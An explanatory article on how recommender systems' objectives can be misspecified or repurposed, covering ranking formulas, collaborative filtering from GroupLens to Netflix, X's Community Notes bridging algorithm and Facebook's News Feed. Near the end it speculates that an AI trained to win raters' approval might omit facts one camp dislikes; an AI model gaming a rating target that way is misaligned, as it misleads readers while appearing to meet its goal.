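# Objective misspecification and repurposing in recommender systems

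## What a recommender's objective is, and how it can be wrong or be changed

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each user from a very large number and ranks them. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, and choose many of the advertisements people see online. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, so it has to predict what to show. Its designers therefore give it an objective, a quantity they build it to increase, such as clicks, sales or minutes of viewing. The objective is distinct from the purpose people have for the system, which may be to inform readers, sell goods or keep friends in touch.

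Many recommender systems now serve a purpose other than the one their designers chose the objective for. Techniques that shops adopted to sell goods now rank news and opinion, and advertising systems carry public messages. This reuse raises the questions of whether the old objective fits the new purpose and who should choose the objective.

### How a feed works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes, in simplified form, the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate for the user. Many systems then compare the top items with one another so that no single topic or source fills the screen.

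X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed, and the notes X (2026) issued with the May update show the same steps in a working product. The candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post. These include the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it or follow its author, and the chances that the user will mark it "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it.

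A ranking formula combines these predictions into one number:

score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, post)

X scores a post by adding up the weighted probabilities of the actions a user might take. Liking and sharing have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. X then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and shows the top of the list. TikTok's formula has had the same form. According to leaked documents quoted in *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), it added up the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, plus the weighted expected playing time.

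The weights greatly affect a post's score. The web page *Engagement Weight Calculator* applies weights from Twitter's documentation to an imaginary post. A 20% chance of a like adds 0.10 to the score, while a 1% chance of a reply that the post's author then engages with adds 0.75. A 2% chance of a negative reaction subtracts 1.48. Twitter's engineers originally gave rare actions large weights so that each action would contribute about equally on average, and later adjusted the weights to improve the platform's metrics. The probabilities in the example are high. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan (2023) estimates that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

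Publishing a recommender's formula without its weights leaves out much of what an outsider would want to know. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out that X did this in January 2026. In discussing an earlier release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued that engagement-driven recommenders follow a well-known template and that people interested in their effects need to know how a platform has configured it.

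Some newer systems merge the steps. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) cites one called OneRec, which replaces the whole pipeline with a single generative model. The paper's own system keeps an earlier ranking stage but trains a model to write out the final list item by item, rewarding it for lists that users are likely to scroll through and respond to. The reward still includes a weighted sum, and people still set the weights by hand.

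### The levels at which an objective exists

"The platform maximises engagement" can be a claim about any of several objectives. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four levels of objective, from the ranking formula up to the company's goals. The prediction model beneath the ranking formula has its own target, which adds a fifth level.

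| Level | What it settles | Typical quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | What the model learns to estimate | Whether this user will click on this post |
| Ranking formula | How much each predicted action counts | Weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and replies |
| Launch metric | Whether a change goes live after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, item views or quality |
| Team goal | Whether a team's work paid off over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, compared with a holdout group |
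| Company goal | What management wants overall | Daily users, revenue, share of rule-breaking content |

A holdout group consists of users from whom the company withholds a change so that it can measure the effect.

The bottom two levels, predictions and the weights on them, are easy to confuse. Predicting that a post will draw comments helps spread it only if comments have a positive weight. In Yan and Li's design, the model learns during training how to balance its prediction errors across clicks, watch time and shares, while people separately set weights by hand to reflect how much the business values each. According to Milli and colleagues, employees at most platforms choose such weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. There is no agreed method for finding the weights that would best serve a long-term goal. Experiments would have to be large and long, and data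 from ordinary use mixes the effect of the weights with differences between users.

An experiment at Facebook shows that the levels can conflict. The company gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer "quality" terms, which push down things like clickbait and pages built only to carry ads. After one month these users were more active on most measures, with views of items up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured dropping the quality terms, while the company's goal of keeping its users favoured leaving them in. YouTube saw a similar pattern over a shorter period when it lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues learned of both cases through leaks, books and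 company statements, so the cases don't show how often the levels conflict.

### Proxies, principals and misspecification

A feed that pursued the company's goal directly would avoid the conflict, but, as Narayanan explains, it could not use revenue or loyalty over a year to decide which post to show one person at one moment. Designers instead use engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, because it provides feedback on every item shown. Engagement is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure.

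Engagement is a fairly good proxy for the platform's own interests. Twitter kept one group of users on a mostly chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts per day than users of the ranked feed. How well engagement reflects value to the user depends on the action. Milli and colleagues call an action "value-faithful" if users take it more often on items they would value on reflection than on items they would not, and by this standard a like is better than a click. But faithful signals tend to be scarce, which makes them harder to predict. In their mathematical model, the weight on an action that is best for the user rises with the action's faithfulness and falls with the noise in its prediction. Designers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep relying on implicit signals (what users do, such as watching) even when explicit ones (what users say they want, such as ratings)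 would be more informative. Netflix moved toward implicit signals because it had far more viewing records than ratings.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, as exam scores do when teachers start teaching to the test.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the objective a system optimizes and the purpose people mean it to serve, and it can occur without any malfunction. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes systems that perform exactly as designed while the signals they optimize diverge from what people value. She argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more predictable than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour mostly learns the reactions. If she is right, better prediction could make the mismatch worse.

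Whether an objective is misspecified also depends on the principal, the person or body whose goals the system is meant to serve. A principal can be a user, an advertiser, an owner or a state, and most recommenders have several. Spotify, for example, has to satisfy both listeners and podcasters, whose goals compete. Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022), in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate*, conclude that such a system cannot fully align with any one group.

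The conflict can arise even among users. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example with eight users and two creators, each of whom will leave the platform if they have fewer than four viewers. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves and those three users are left with the first. If it instead matches the second creator with one of the five who is nearly indifferent between the two, both creators stay. That user loses a little and the first creator loses a viewer, but the other three users gain a lot. Predicting preferences more accurately would not settle whether this trade is right. That depends on how much each party's interests should count, which someone has to decide as part of setting the objective.

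### Four kinds of repurposing

Repurposing means using a system, or part of one, for a purpose other than the one its designers had in mind when they chose its objective. The simplest way is to give the system new items to recommend. Amazon introduced the first widely known large-scale online recommender in the late 1990s to suggest products, and social media platforms made recommendation central only in the 2010s. Boutilier and colleagues tell readers interested in shops to replace "creator" with "vendor" and "engagement" with "sales" in their model. The equations stay the same after the substitution, but this doesn't establish that a click on a news story is as good a sign of benefit to the reader as a purchase is to the shop.

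A system can also gain a new principal while its items and code stay the same, as when a company buys a social network or a health agency pays for space in an advertising system designed for shops. A ranking that suited the old principal may be wrong for the new one.

Changing the metric is usually a deliberate correction. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer term more users kept coming back. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) proposes a way for a news publisher to steer a recommender trained on engagement toward editorial aims while keeping personalisation. In such cases, the new objective is applied to a system and data that the old one shaped.

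Finally, engineers can reuse one component elsewhere. X ported the transformer in its feed from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released. X took the network's design and adapted it to predict likes and replies instead of text, so the old objective did not carry over. A trained click predictor moved from advertisements to news, however, keeps its objective because it still estimates clicks.

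These categories overlap in practice. A new owner may well bring in a new metric.

### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named the "portability trap", the error of assuming that a tool built for one social setting will work in another. Writing about efforts to make machine learning fair, they trace the error to habits in computer science. Programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning practitioners group problems by their mathematical form, so one classification method appears equally suited to predicting which defendants will reoffend, which borrowers will default and which applicants will make bad employees.

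Their illustration comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed there. The engineers had considered different electrical sockets but not how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich calls such built-in expectations about use a "script", which works only where the surrounding arrangements match it.

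Selbst and colleagues think retraining on local data, the obvious remedy, is insufficient because a new setting can differ in more than its statistics. The same applies to recommenders. An engineer who retrains a click model on news will get good predictions of clicks on news, but retraining does not establish whether those clicks indicate that readers are better informed.

Selbst and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and it goes too far in places. They write that moving a tool to a new context will always disrupt its script, yet X's reuse of Grok-1's design gives no obvious reason for that concern, because X gave the network a new target. The danger seems greatest when the objective is reused along with the code and nobody asks again why it was a good objective.

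A repurposed objective differs from one that was wrong from the start. YouTube's click target suited YouTube's own videos, users and business poorly, and it had not been carried over from another use. A shop's recommender that raises sales may be doing what the shop wants, and become misspecified only when someone applies it to news. If the objective would still work well in its original use, the move caused the problem. Such a problem can be hard to detect because the dashboards were carried over with the objective and may still look healthy.

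Real cases are rarely so clear. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop where several participants had found that engagement and quality conflicted more for political and health content than for other material. In a 2022 experiment, Twitter users who rated posts from their own feeds wanted political posts slightly less than others (by 0.18 standard deviations). Both findings suggest that one formula can fit some items better than others, as one would expect if applying it to new items causes part of the harm. Lerman points to contrary evidence from the MusicLab experiment, in which researchers ranked songs by unknown artists according to earlier downloads. The winners varied widely between identical runs and bore little relation to the songs' quality, so the proxy performed badly even though nobody had repurposed it.

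## Collaborative filtering: used to sort news, then to sell goods, then to select fact-checks

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the ratings or behaviour of other people. It needs no description of the items, so one program can handle news articles, films or kitchen goods. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, call the technique "domain free" and count this among its main attractions. This also makes it unusually easy to repurpose. Over about thirty years, engineers have used collaborative filtering to sort news, sell goods and decide which fact-checks appear under posts on X.

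### Ratings of news and music

Collaborative filtering was used to sort information before it was used to sell products. According to Koren and colleagues, the developers of Tapestry, an early system for filtering messages and documents, coined the term. A Tapestry user could ask for articles that a particular colleague had called excellent, but had to know in advance whose judgement to trust. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) removed that requirement for readers of Usenet, a worldwide collection of more than 8,000 discussion boards that carried about 100 megabytes of new material a day.

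GroupLens users rated articles from 1 to 5 after reading them. The software compared each pair of users on the articles both had rated and calculated a correlation, from −1 for people who always disagreed to +1 for people who always agreed. To predict a user's rating of a new article, it started from that user's average and adjusted it according to what others thought:

prediction = user's average + Σ [correlation × (other's rating − other's average)] / Σ |correlation|

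In an example from Resnick and colleagues, Ken's past ratings correlate perfectly with Meg's (+1), not at all with Nan's (0) and negatively with Lee's. Meg gives a new article a high rating and Lee gives it a low one. Both ratings raise the prediction for Ken, because he tends to agree with Meg and disagree with Lee. The formula uses how far each rating is from that person's average, so a generous rater and a harsh one can still inform each other's predictions.

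GroupLens served the reader. It supplied a predicted score for each article, and the reader's own news program sorted articles by score, hid low-scoring ones or just displayed the score. Resnick and colleagues could therefore simply tell users to enter the rating they wished GroupLens had predicted. Users who rated dishonestly would get worse predictions.

Users had much less reason to rate articles when they could wait for others to do it. In a four-person pilot at the University of Minnesota, the researchers dropped one film discussion board because it was so busy that nobody would read even a quarter of the articles. GroupLens also recorded how long people spent on each article, which took no effort from them, but its predictions did not yet use this implicit signal. Resnick and colleagues also worried that the "global village" might break up into isolated tribes if readers saw only what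 like-minded people recommended. David Maltz's system already offered an alternative, giving each article a single score for all readers.

Ringo applied the idea to music. In *Social Information Filtering*, Shardanand and Maes (1995) report that new users received a list of 125 artists and rated them from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7. Users were told to rate how much they liked listening to an artist and to ignore musical skill and originality. To test the system, Shardanand and Maes hid a fifth of the ratings of 1,000 users and tried to predict them. Guessing each artist's average rating gave a typical error of 1.3 points, while their preferred method, which used the ratings of people with similar tastes, gave 1.1. The gain was larger for music that users loved or hated, where the error fell from 1.8 points to 1.2.

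Shardanand and Maes expected the technique to work for books, films, news articles and products as well. Part of their funding came from an MIT consortium named "News in the Future". Business was the first to extend the technique. According to *From the archives*, a post on a word-of-mouth marketing site, Ringo became a company, Firefly, which added films and websites, and Microsoft later bought it.

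### Amazon's item-to-item method

By 2003 Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products. Comparing a customer with millions of others while a web page loaded was too slow. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, solved this by comparing products with products. Shardanand and Maes had tried a similar artist-to-artist method on Ringo's data and found it accurate but unable to make as many predictions. Amazon's version works as follows:

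1. Take one product and find every customer who bought it.
2. List the other products those customers bought and record each pair.
3. Calculate how similar the products in each pair are, and store the results in a table.
4. When a customer visits, look up the products most similar to those the customer has bought or rated, combine the lists and recommend the most popular or most closely related products.

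Amazon does the first three steps in advance. The time the last step takes depends only on how many things the customer has bought or rated, so it stays fast as the shop grows.

A common measure for the third step is the cosine. For plain purchase records, it equals the number of people who bought both items divided by the square root of the product of each item's total buyers. Dividing by the totals keeps bestsellers from filling everyone's recommendation list. Suppose 100 people bought a programming book, 25 bought a rarer one, and 20 bought both. The similarity is 20/√(100 × 25) = 0.4. If 50 of the 100 also bought a bestseller with 10,000 buyers, more people bought both books, but the similarity is only 50/√(100 × 10,000) = 0.05.

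Amazon still used ratings where customers supplied them, but purchases became a main source of data. Because every sale leaves a record without anyone having to rate anything, purchases removed the shortage of data that had troubled GroupLens. But a purchase doesn't mean the same thing as a rating. GroupLens readers rated an article after finishing it, whereas customers buy a product before using it, and it may be a gift. A purchase also can't express dislike. As Koren and colleagues explain, a system that works from behaviour can infer only "probably likes" or "probably not interested", and has to attach more confidence to actions that people repeat.

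Collaborative filtering also gained a new principal, the retailer. Linden and colleagues describe recommendations as a form of targeted marketing and judge them by click-through and conversion, the rates at which people click on a recommendation and then buy. They report that both rates were far higher than for banner advertisements and lists of top sellers, but give no figures and no measure of customers' satisfaction with their purchases. Sales are a fair test for a shop, but they don't measure whether customers end up better off.

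The interests of shop and customer can diverge. *Recommender Systems II* (2022), a lecture outline from Carnegie Mellon University, shows this with a formula for expected revenue, which multiplies the revenue from each item by the probability that its recommendation will succeed. Recommending an item that earns $10 and has a 5% chance of selling brings in 50 cents on average, while recommending one that earns $4 and has a 10% chance brings in 40 cents. A seller maximising expected revenue would recommend the first, although the customer is twice as likely to buy the second. Linden and colleagues describe no such weighting at Amazon. GroupLens had no reason to weight articles by revenue, since they brought in none.

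### The Netflix Prize and matrix factorization

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, still collected ratings that customers gave deliberately, from one to five stars. In 2006 it released more than 100 million of them, from about 500,000 anonymous customers and covering more than 17,000 films, and offered $1 million to the first team to predict withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Accuracy was measured by root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight by squaring each error before averaging. Netflix's system scored 0.9514, and the prize required 0.8563.

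Koren, Bell and Volinsky led for much of the contest. They achieved an improvement of 8.43% in 2007 and, with another team, 9.46% in 2008. A larger alliance, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won the prize in 2009, and *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of its method. Entries by Koren and colleagues combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of one technique, matrix factorization.

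The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. Only about 1% of the cells contain a rating, and the task is to fill in the rest. Matrix factorization gives each film and each customer a short list of numbers, or factors, and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. If one factor ran from escapist to serious, a solemn drama would have a large positive value on it, and so would a customer who likes solemn dramas. The product of the two values would be positive, which would raise the prediction. For a customer who prefers escapist films, the product would be negative and would lower it.

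The program finds the factor values that best reproduce the known ratings, without anyone specifying what the factors mean. When Koren and colleagues plotted the two most important factors in the Netflix data, one separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious stories with strong female leads, and the other separated quirky independent films from mainstream ones.

Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with such matches. Some films are widely liked, and some customers are hard to please. The model therefore includes a separate term for each:

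predicted rating = overall mean + film's bias + customer's bias + (film's factors × customer's factors)

In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below average. The initial estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The formula's last term then adjusts this estimate for Joe's particular tastes.

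To learn all these numbers, the program minimises the squared errors on known ratings plus a penalty on the size of the numbers. The penalty, called regularization, keeps the program from assigning extreme numbers to a film or customer based on only two or three ratings. The last term in the prediction was the most valuable to Netflix, because without it every customer would get the same ranking of films.

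### How Community Notes selects a note

In January 2021 Twitter, now X, began a pilot scheme named Birdwatch, which it later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes to add context to posts that they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. A large or well-organised group could meet such a requirement by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, all of them at Twitter, describe the rule that replaced it, which uses the model from the Netflix Prize with a single factor:

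predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

An intercept is the same as a bias in the film model. The rater intercept is high for people who find most notes helpful. The rater factor places each person on a scale of viewpoints. The program infers this scale from ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. The note factor shows which end of the scale a note appeals to. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for lenient raters and shared viewpoints.

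Netflix needed the whole sum to choose a film for one person. Twitter fits the whole sum but uses only the note intercept, and publishes the note to everyone if the intercept is at least 0.40. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the method's usual purpose, personalisation. The term that mattered most to Netflix now identifies partisan approval so that the program can exclude it. Community Notes thus gives each note one score for all readers, as Maltz's system did, but discounts agreement among like-minded people.

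To see the effect, suppose 100 people rate three notes. Eighty belong to a larger camp with a rater factor of +1, and twenty to a smaller camp with a factor of −1. All have a rater intercept of 0. The overall mean, which the program estimates from these and many other notes, is 0.30.

| Note | Approval in larger camp | Approval in smaller camp | Total approval | Note factor | Note intercept | Published? |
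|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 84% | +0.40 | 0.30 | No |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| C | 10% | 90% | 26% | −0.40 | 0.20 | No |

Note A has the most approval and would just have passed the old 84% rule, but its intercept of 0.30 is too low for publication. The model reproduces the note's ratings as 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.00 in the larger camp and 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the smaller one. Note B passes even though nine fewer people approve of it. In this simplified case, the intercept equals the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the overall mean, so the camp of twenty counts as much as the camp of eighty.

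The real program has to estimate the factors too, and from very little data. In the pilot, half the notes had four ratings or fewer. If only members of the larger camp have rated a note, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether they liked its quality or its slant. Wojcik and colleagues make the model attribute such approval mostly to slant by setting the penalty on intercepts at five times the penalty on factors. Suppose everyone in the larger camp approves of a note that nobody else has rated. The model must then account for approval 0.70 above the mean, and the split with the smallest penalty assigns about 0.58 to the factor and only 0.12 to the intercept. The note remains unpublished until people with other viewpoints approve of it.

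The program also removes unreliable raters. It fits the model once, gives each note a provisional result, and checks how often each person's early ratings matched those results. It then drops people who matched less than 66% of the time, along with some who wrote poor notes, and fits the model again. In the pilot, these filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

GroupLens did not need such a filter, because dishonest ratings made the system's predictions for that rater less accurate. A Community Notes rating affects what everyone sees and brings the rater no better recommendations, so using the technique for a public purpose removed this incentive to be honest. The filter provides a substitute incentive, but it rewards raters for agreeing with the eventual result, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty.

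Bridging, as it is now called, ranks items higher when people who usually disagree approve of them. Community Notes is its best-known use. Polis, a tool for public consultations, uses it too, grouping participants by opinion and highlighting statements that all the groups support. Researchers have since tested bridging as a way to rank posts in feeds.

### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. The researchers randomly assigned people to see potentially misleading posts with or without a note, then asked whether they agreed with each post's main claim. In December 2021, people who saw notes selected by the new formula were 41% less likely to agree than people who saw no note. Notes that passed the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. Democrats and Republicans both found the new formula's notes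 more helpful than the alternatives, by about three and ten percentage points respectively.

The researchers had used the December results to choose among formulas, so those results may overstate the chosen formula's effect. A second survey in April 2022 tested the formula on 46 new notes and found a reduction of about 26%, which is probably the better estimate. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the notes had no clear effect when the survey asked whether the post was "accurate" instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people accept a factual correction and still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

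Twitter then ran a randomised experiment on the live service, withholding notes from some users. People who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes than people who didn't. The company was testing its own product, but random assignment makes this fairly strong evidence about how individuals respond to a note.

Evidence on how far a post spreads overall is much less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two analyses by Chuai and colleagues, one in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61% and another that found no effect on engagement. It also cites Wirtschafter and Majumder, who found that people gained followers and likes after one of their posts received a note. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) studied the same group of people and reached the conclusion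 stated in its title.

These findings can be reconciled because Twitter's experiment measured what people did after seeing a note, while a post's total spread also includes shares made before the note appeared. A note that changes readers' minds can still appear too late to change the total much.

### Delay, unpublished notes and manipulation

Most notes are never published, and those that are usually arrive late. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that X published 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Most posts are past their peak of attention by then. The share of notes rated helpful reached 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. Volunteers were also leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were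 still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

Some notes are bad and others duplicate one another, so a low publication rate is not in itself a failure. Wojcik and colleagues chose strict settings because they considered publishing a bad note worse than leaving a good one unpublished. It is more worrying that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it to users, a figure Truong and colleagues take from earlier research.

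To find out how much of this is due to the formula, Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. The code worked well when 2,000 raters with no political division each rated all 2,000 notes. It failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse as on X. The code failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes under every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those published were unhelpful.

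The simulations also included bad raters, who rated poor notes normally but marked good ones down. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes. The filter caught most bad raters while they were rare, but at about 12% they shifted the provisional results, and the filter then compared honest raters against results that the bad raters had skewed. In other simulations, coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes with a particular slant.

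These results come from simulated people, so they show that a determined minority could disable the formula, not that one has done so. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on X, and other research has found that volunteers tend to choose their political opponents' posts to rate. Bridging makes it hard for a faction to get its own notes published, because they need approval from the other side. Blocking a note is easier, because the faction only has to withhold its approval.

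### The objection that agreement is not truth

The formula does not measure whether a note is true. Note C in the example above could be accurate and remain unpublished because the larger camp dislikes it, and a mistaken note could be published if both camps share the mistake. Wojcik and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy. They also recognise that requiring agreement could, at the extreme, make the system useful only for trivial topics, though they report seeing good notes on contentious political and health questions.

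Their survey does not fully answer the objection. It treats a note as informative if readers become less likely to agree with the post, and a persuasive but false note would have the same effect.

Defenders can point to a study, cited by Wojcik and colleagues, in which small, politically balanced groups rated the accuracy of headlines, and their ratings predicted what most professional fact-checkers would conclude. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge early findings that community fact-checkers can be about as accurate as professionals. But the headline study assembled balanced groups and asked them about accuracy, while Community Notes volunteers choose what to rate and judge whether a note is helpful, which gives tone and style a larger role.

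Another defence is that a correction helps only if people believe it. In one US survey that Wojcik and colleagues cite, about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* reports that people trusted community notes more than plain warning labels, whatever their politics. If so, a system that publishes fewer true corrections might change more minds than one that publishes many corrections that half the audience dismisses. Nobody seems to have measured that trade-off directly.

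Agreement across camps therefore seems to be a reasonable proxy for whether readers will accept a correction, but a weaker one for whether the correction is right. This difference matters more on platforms where notes have replaced professional fact-checkers, because an unpublished note may have been the only correction available. If fact-checkers also work on the platform, an unpublished note leaves readers no worse off than before.

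### Other platforms and notes written by AI

Truong and colleagues report that Facebook and TikTok have begun to replace traditional fact-checking with versions of Community Notes, at least in the United States, and that both adopted X's core algorithm. Meta, which owns Facebook, launched its scheme in March 2025. It soon had 70,000 contributors and about 15,000 notes, of which Meta published roughly 6%. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. YouTube began testing viewer-written notes in 2024.

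Copying the formula repurposes it again, though more mildly, because the purpose stays much the same. Twitter's researchers set the penalties and the 0.40 threshold using a few thousand American volunteers, and said it was unclear how well their results would apply outside the United States. A single scale of viewpoints may also describe some populations badly. Outsiders can examine such problems on X because X publishes the code and the ratings. Truong and colleagues could test only X's code because neither Meta nor TikTok provides access to its data or algorithm.

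X has tried to get notes written sooner. *Request a Note*, by Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, describes a feature that lets ordinary users ask for a note on a post. Once enough people have asked, X alerts some of its most successful note writers. In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI programs write notes, while human volunteers still decide by their ratings which to publish.

AI programs can produce first drafts of notes sooner, but each draft still needs approval from people who usually disagree, and a flood of new notes could leave volunteers with less attention for each one. Developers can also use the ratings as a training target. A program trained to win approval from both camps might learn to write clearly, cite good sources and avoid sneering, but it might also learn to omit a fact that one camp does not want to hear. The formula would score a note that omitted such a fact the same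 as one that included it if both received the same ratings.

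## Facebook: ad-click prediction applied to the News Feed

Facebook's engineers applied a method for choosing advertisements to the News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the site. They replaced ad clicks with likes and shares, but still showed people the items they were most likely to respond to. Twitter's researchers made a bigger change when they applied the Netflix formula for films to fact-checks, because they used a different part of its output.

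### From advertisements to posts

Facebook ranked posts before it used machine learning to do so. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes EdgeRank, the formula in use in 2010. EdgeRank combined a score for how much a user wanted to hear from the poster, a weight for the type of item and a preference for newer items. Engineers set the weights by hand. For example, they gave photos more weight than text because they expected photos to engage people more.

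Facebook's machine learning came from advertising, according to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had managed a Microsoft team that used machine learning to get more people to click on ads in Bing. He joined Facebook in 2012, when the company was expanding its ad business around the time it went public, and soon ran a similar team there. A model trained on past clicks might learn that women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men do, and Facebook would then show more of those ads to women. Facebook's data let it target much narrower groups, such as women aged 25 to 34 who liked pages about yoga. Within a year, the team had built tools that cut the time to build, train and test a model from between six and eight weeks to one week.

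The News Feed team wanted to use the same techniques. A model trained on past likes and shares could predict which posts each user would like or share, and Facebook could place those posts higher in that user's feed. Someone who liked dogs would see friends' posts about dogs nearer the top.

In 2014 Quiñonero took charge of a new group, Applied Machine Learning, which made the techniques available to the whole company through a platform named FBLearner Flow. Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow* lists as the first design requirement that engineers should implement each algorithm once, in a form others could reuse. Fewer than 150 people wrote the training programs, and more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used them. By May 2016 the engineers had trained over a million models, for purposes that included ranking the feed, ordering search results and filtering out offensive posts. The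 Next Platform reported that Jeffrey Dunn, who announced the platform, had also worked on click prediction at Microsoft.

Facebook thus reused modelling techniques, tools and a way of testing new models from its ad system in the News Feed. The feed's models learned from likes and shares instead of ad clicks, but all of these are immediate, recorded responses by one person to one item.

A shop that pays for ad clicks can compare its spending with its sales and take its money elsewhere if the clicks turn out to be worthless, which provides an outside check on whether a click is a good proxy. The News Feed had no such check, because nobody pays for a like on a news story or loses money if the like was a poor sign that the reader had learned anything. Facebook could still see whether users came back, but that signal is slow and does not measure whether they were well informed.

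Facebook might have ended up with a similar feed without its ad team. EdgeRank already favoured content that engineers expected to be engaging, and other platforms adopted engagement prediction during the same decade. The advertising work probably better explains how quickly Facebook adopted engagement prediction than why it did so.

### The launch rule

Hao describes how Facebook decides whether to use a new model, drawing on Krishna Gade, who was engineering manager for the News Feed from 2016 to 2018. A team trains the model, tests it on a small group of users and measures the effect on engagement, including likes, comments and shares. If engagement falls too much, the team discards the model. Otherwise, it deploys the model and keeps monitoring engagement.

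The same test applied to models that ranked posts and to models that detected posts breaking Facebook's rules. Suppose a team wants to reduce misinformation. Let Q be how well a model does that, E the level of engagement and t the largest loss that managers will accept. The team's task is then:

maximise Q(new model), subject to E(new model) ≥ E(current model) − t

If false or inflammatory posts attract more comments than other posts, a filter that catches more of them will usually reduce engagement more. A limit on lost engagement therefore tends to exclude the most effective filters first. Narayanan gives an example from early 2021, when Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

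The limit on engagement losses had much the same effect at Facebook as an instruction to increase engagement, because so much else in the company pushed engagement up. Teams tried to raise measures such as L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Hao reports that pay incentives depended on engagement and growth, and that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance. A task force set up in 2017 concluded that reducing political polarisation would lower engagement. It described some of its own ideas as "antigrowth", and most did not go ahead. A former researcher told Hao that his team had proposed showing less of the gloomy material to users who seemed depressed. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of that proposal.

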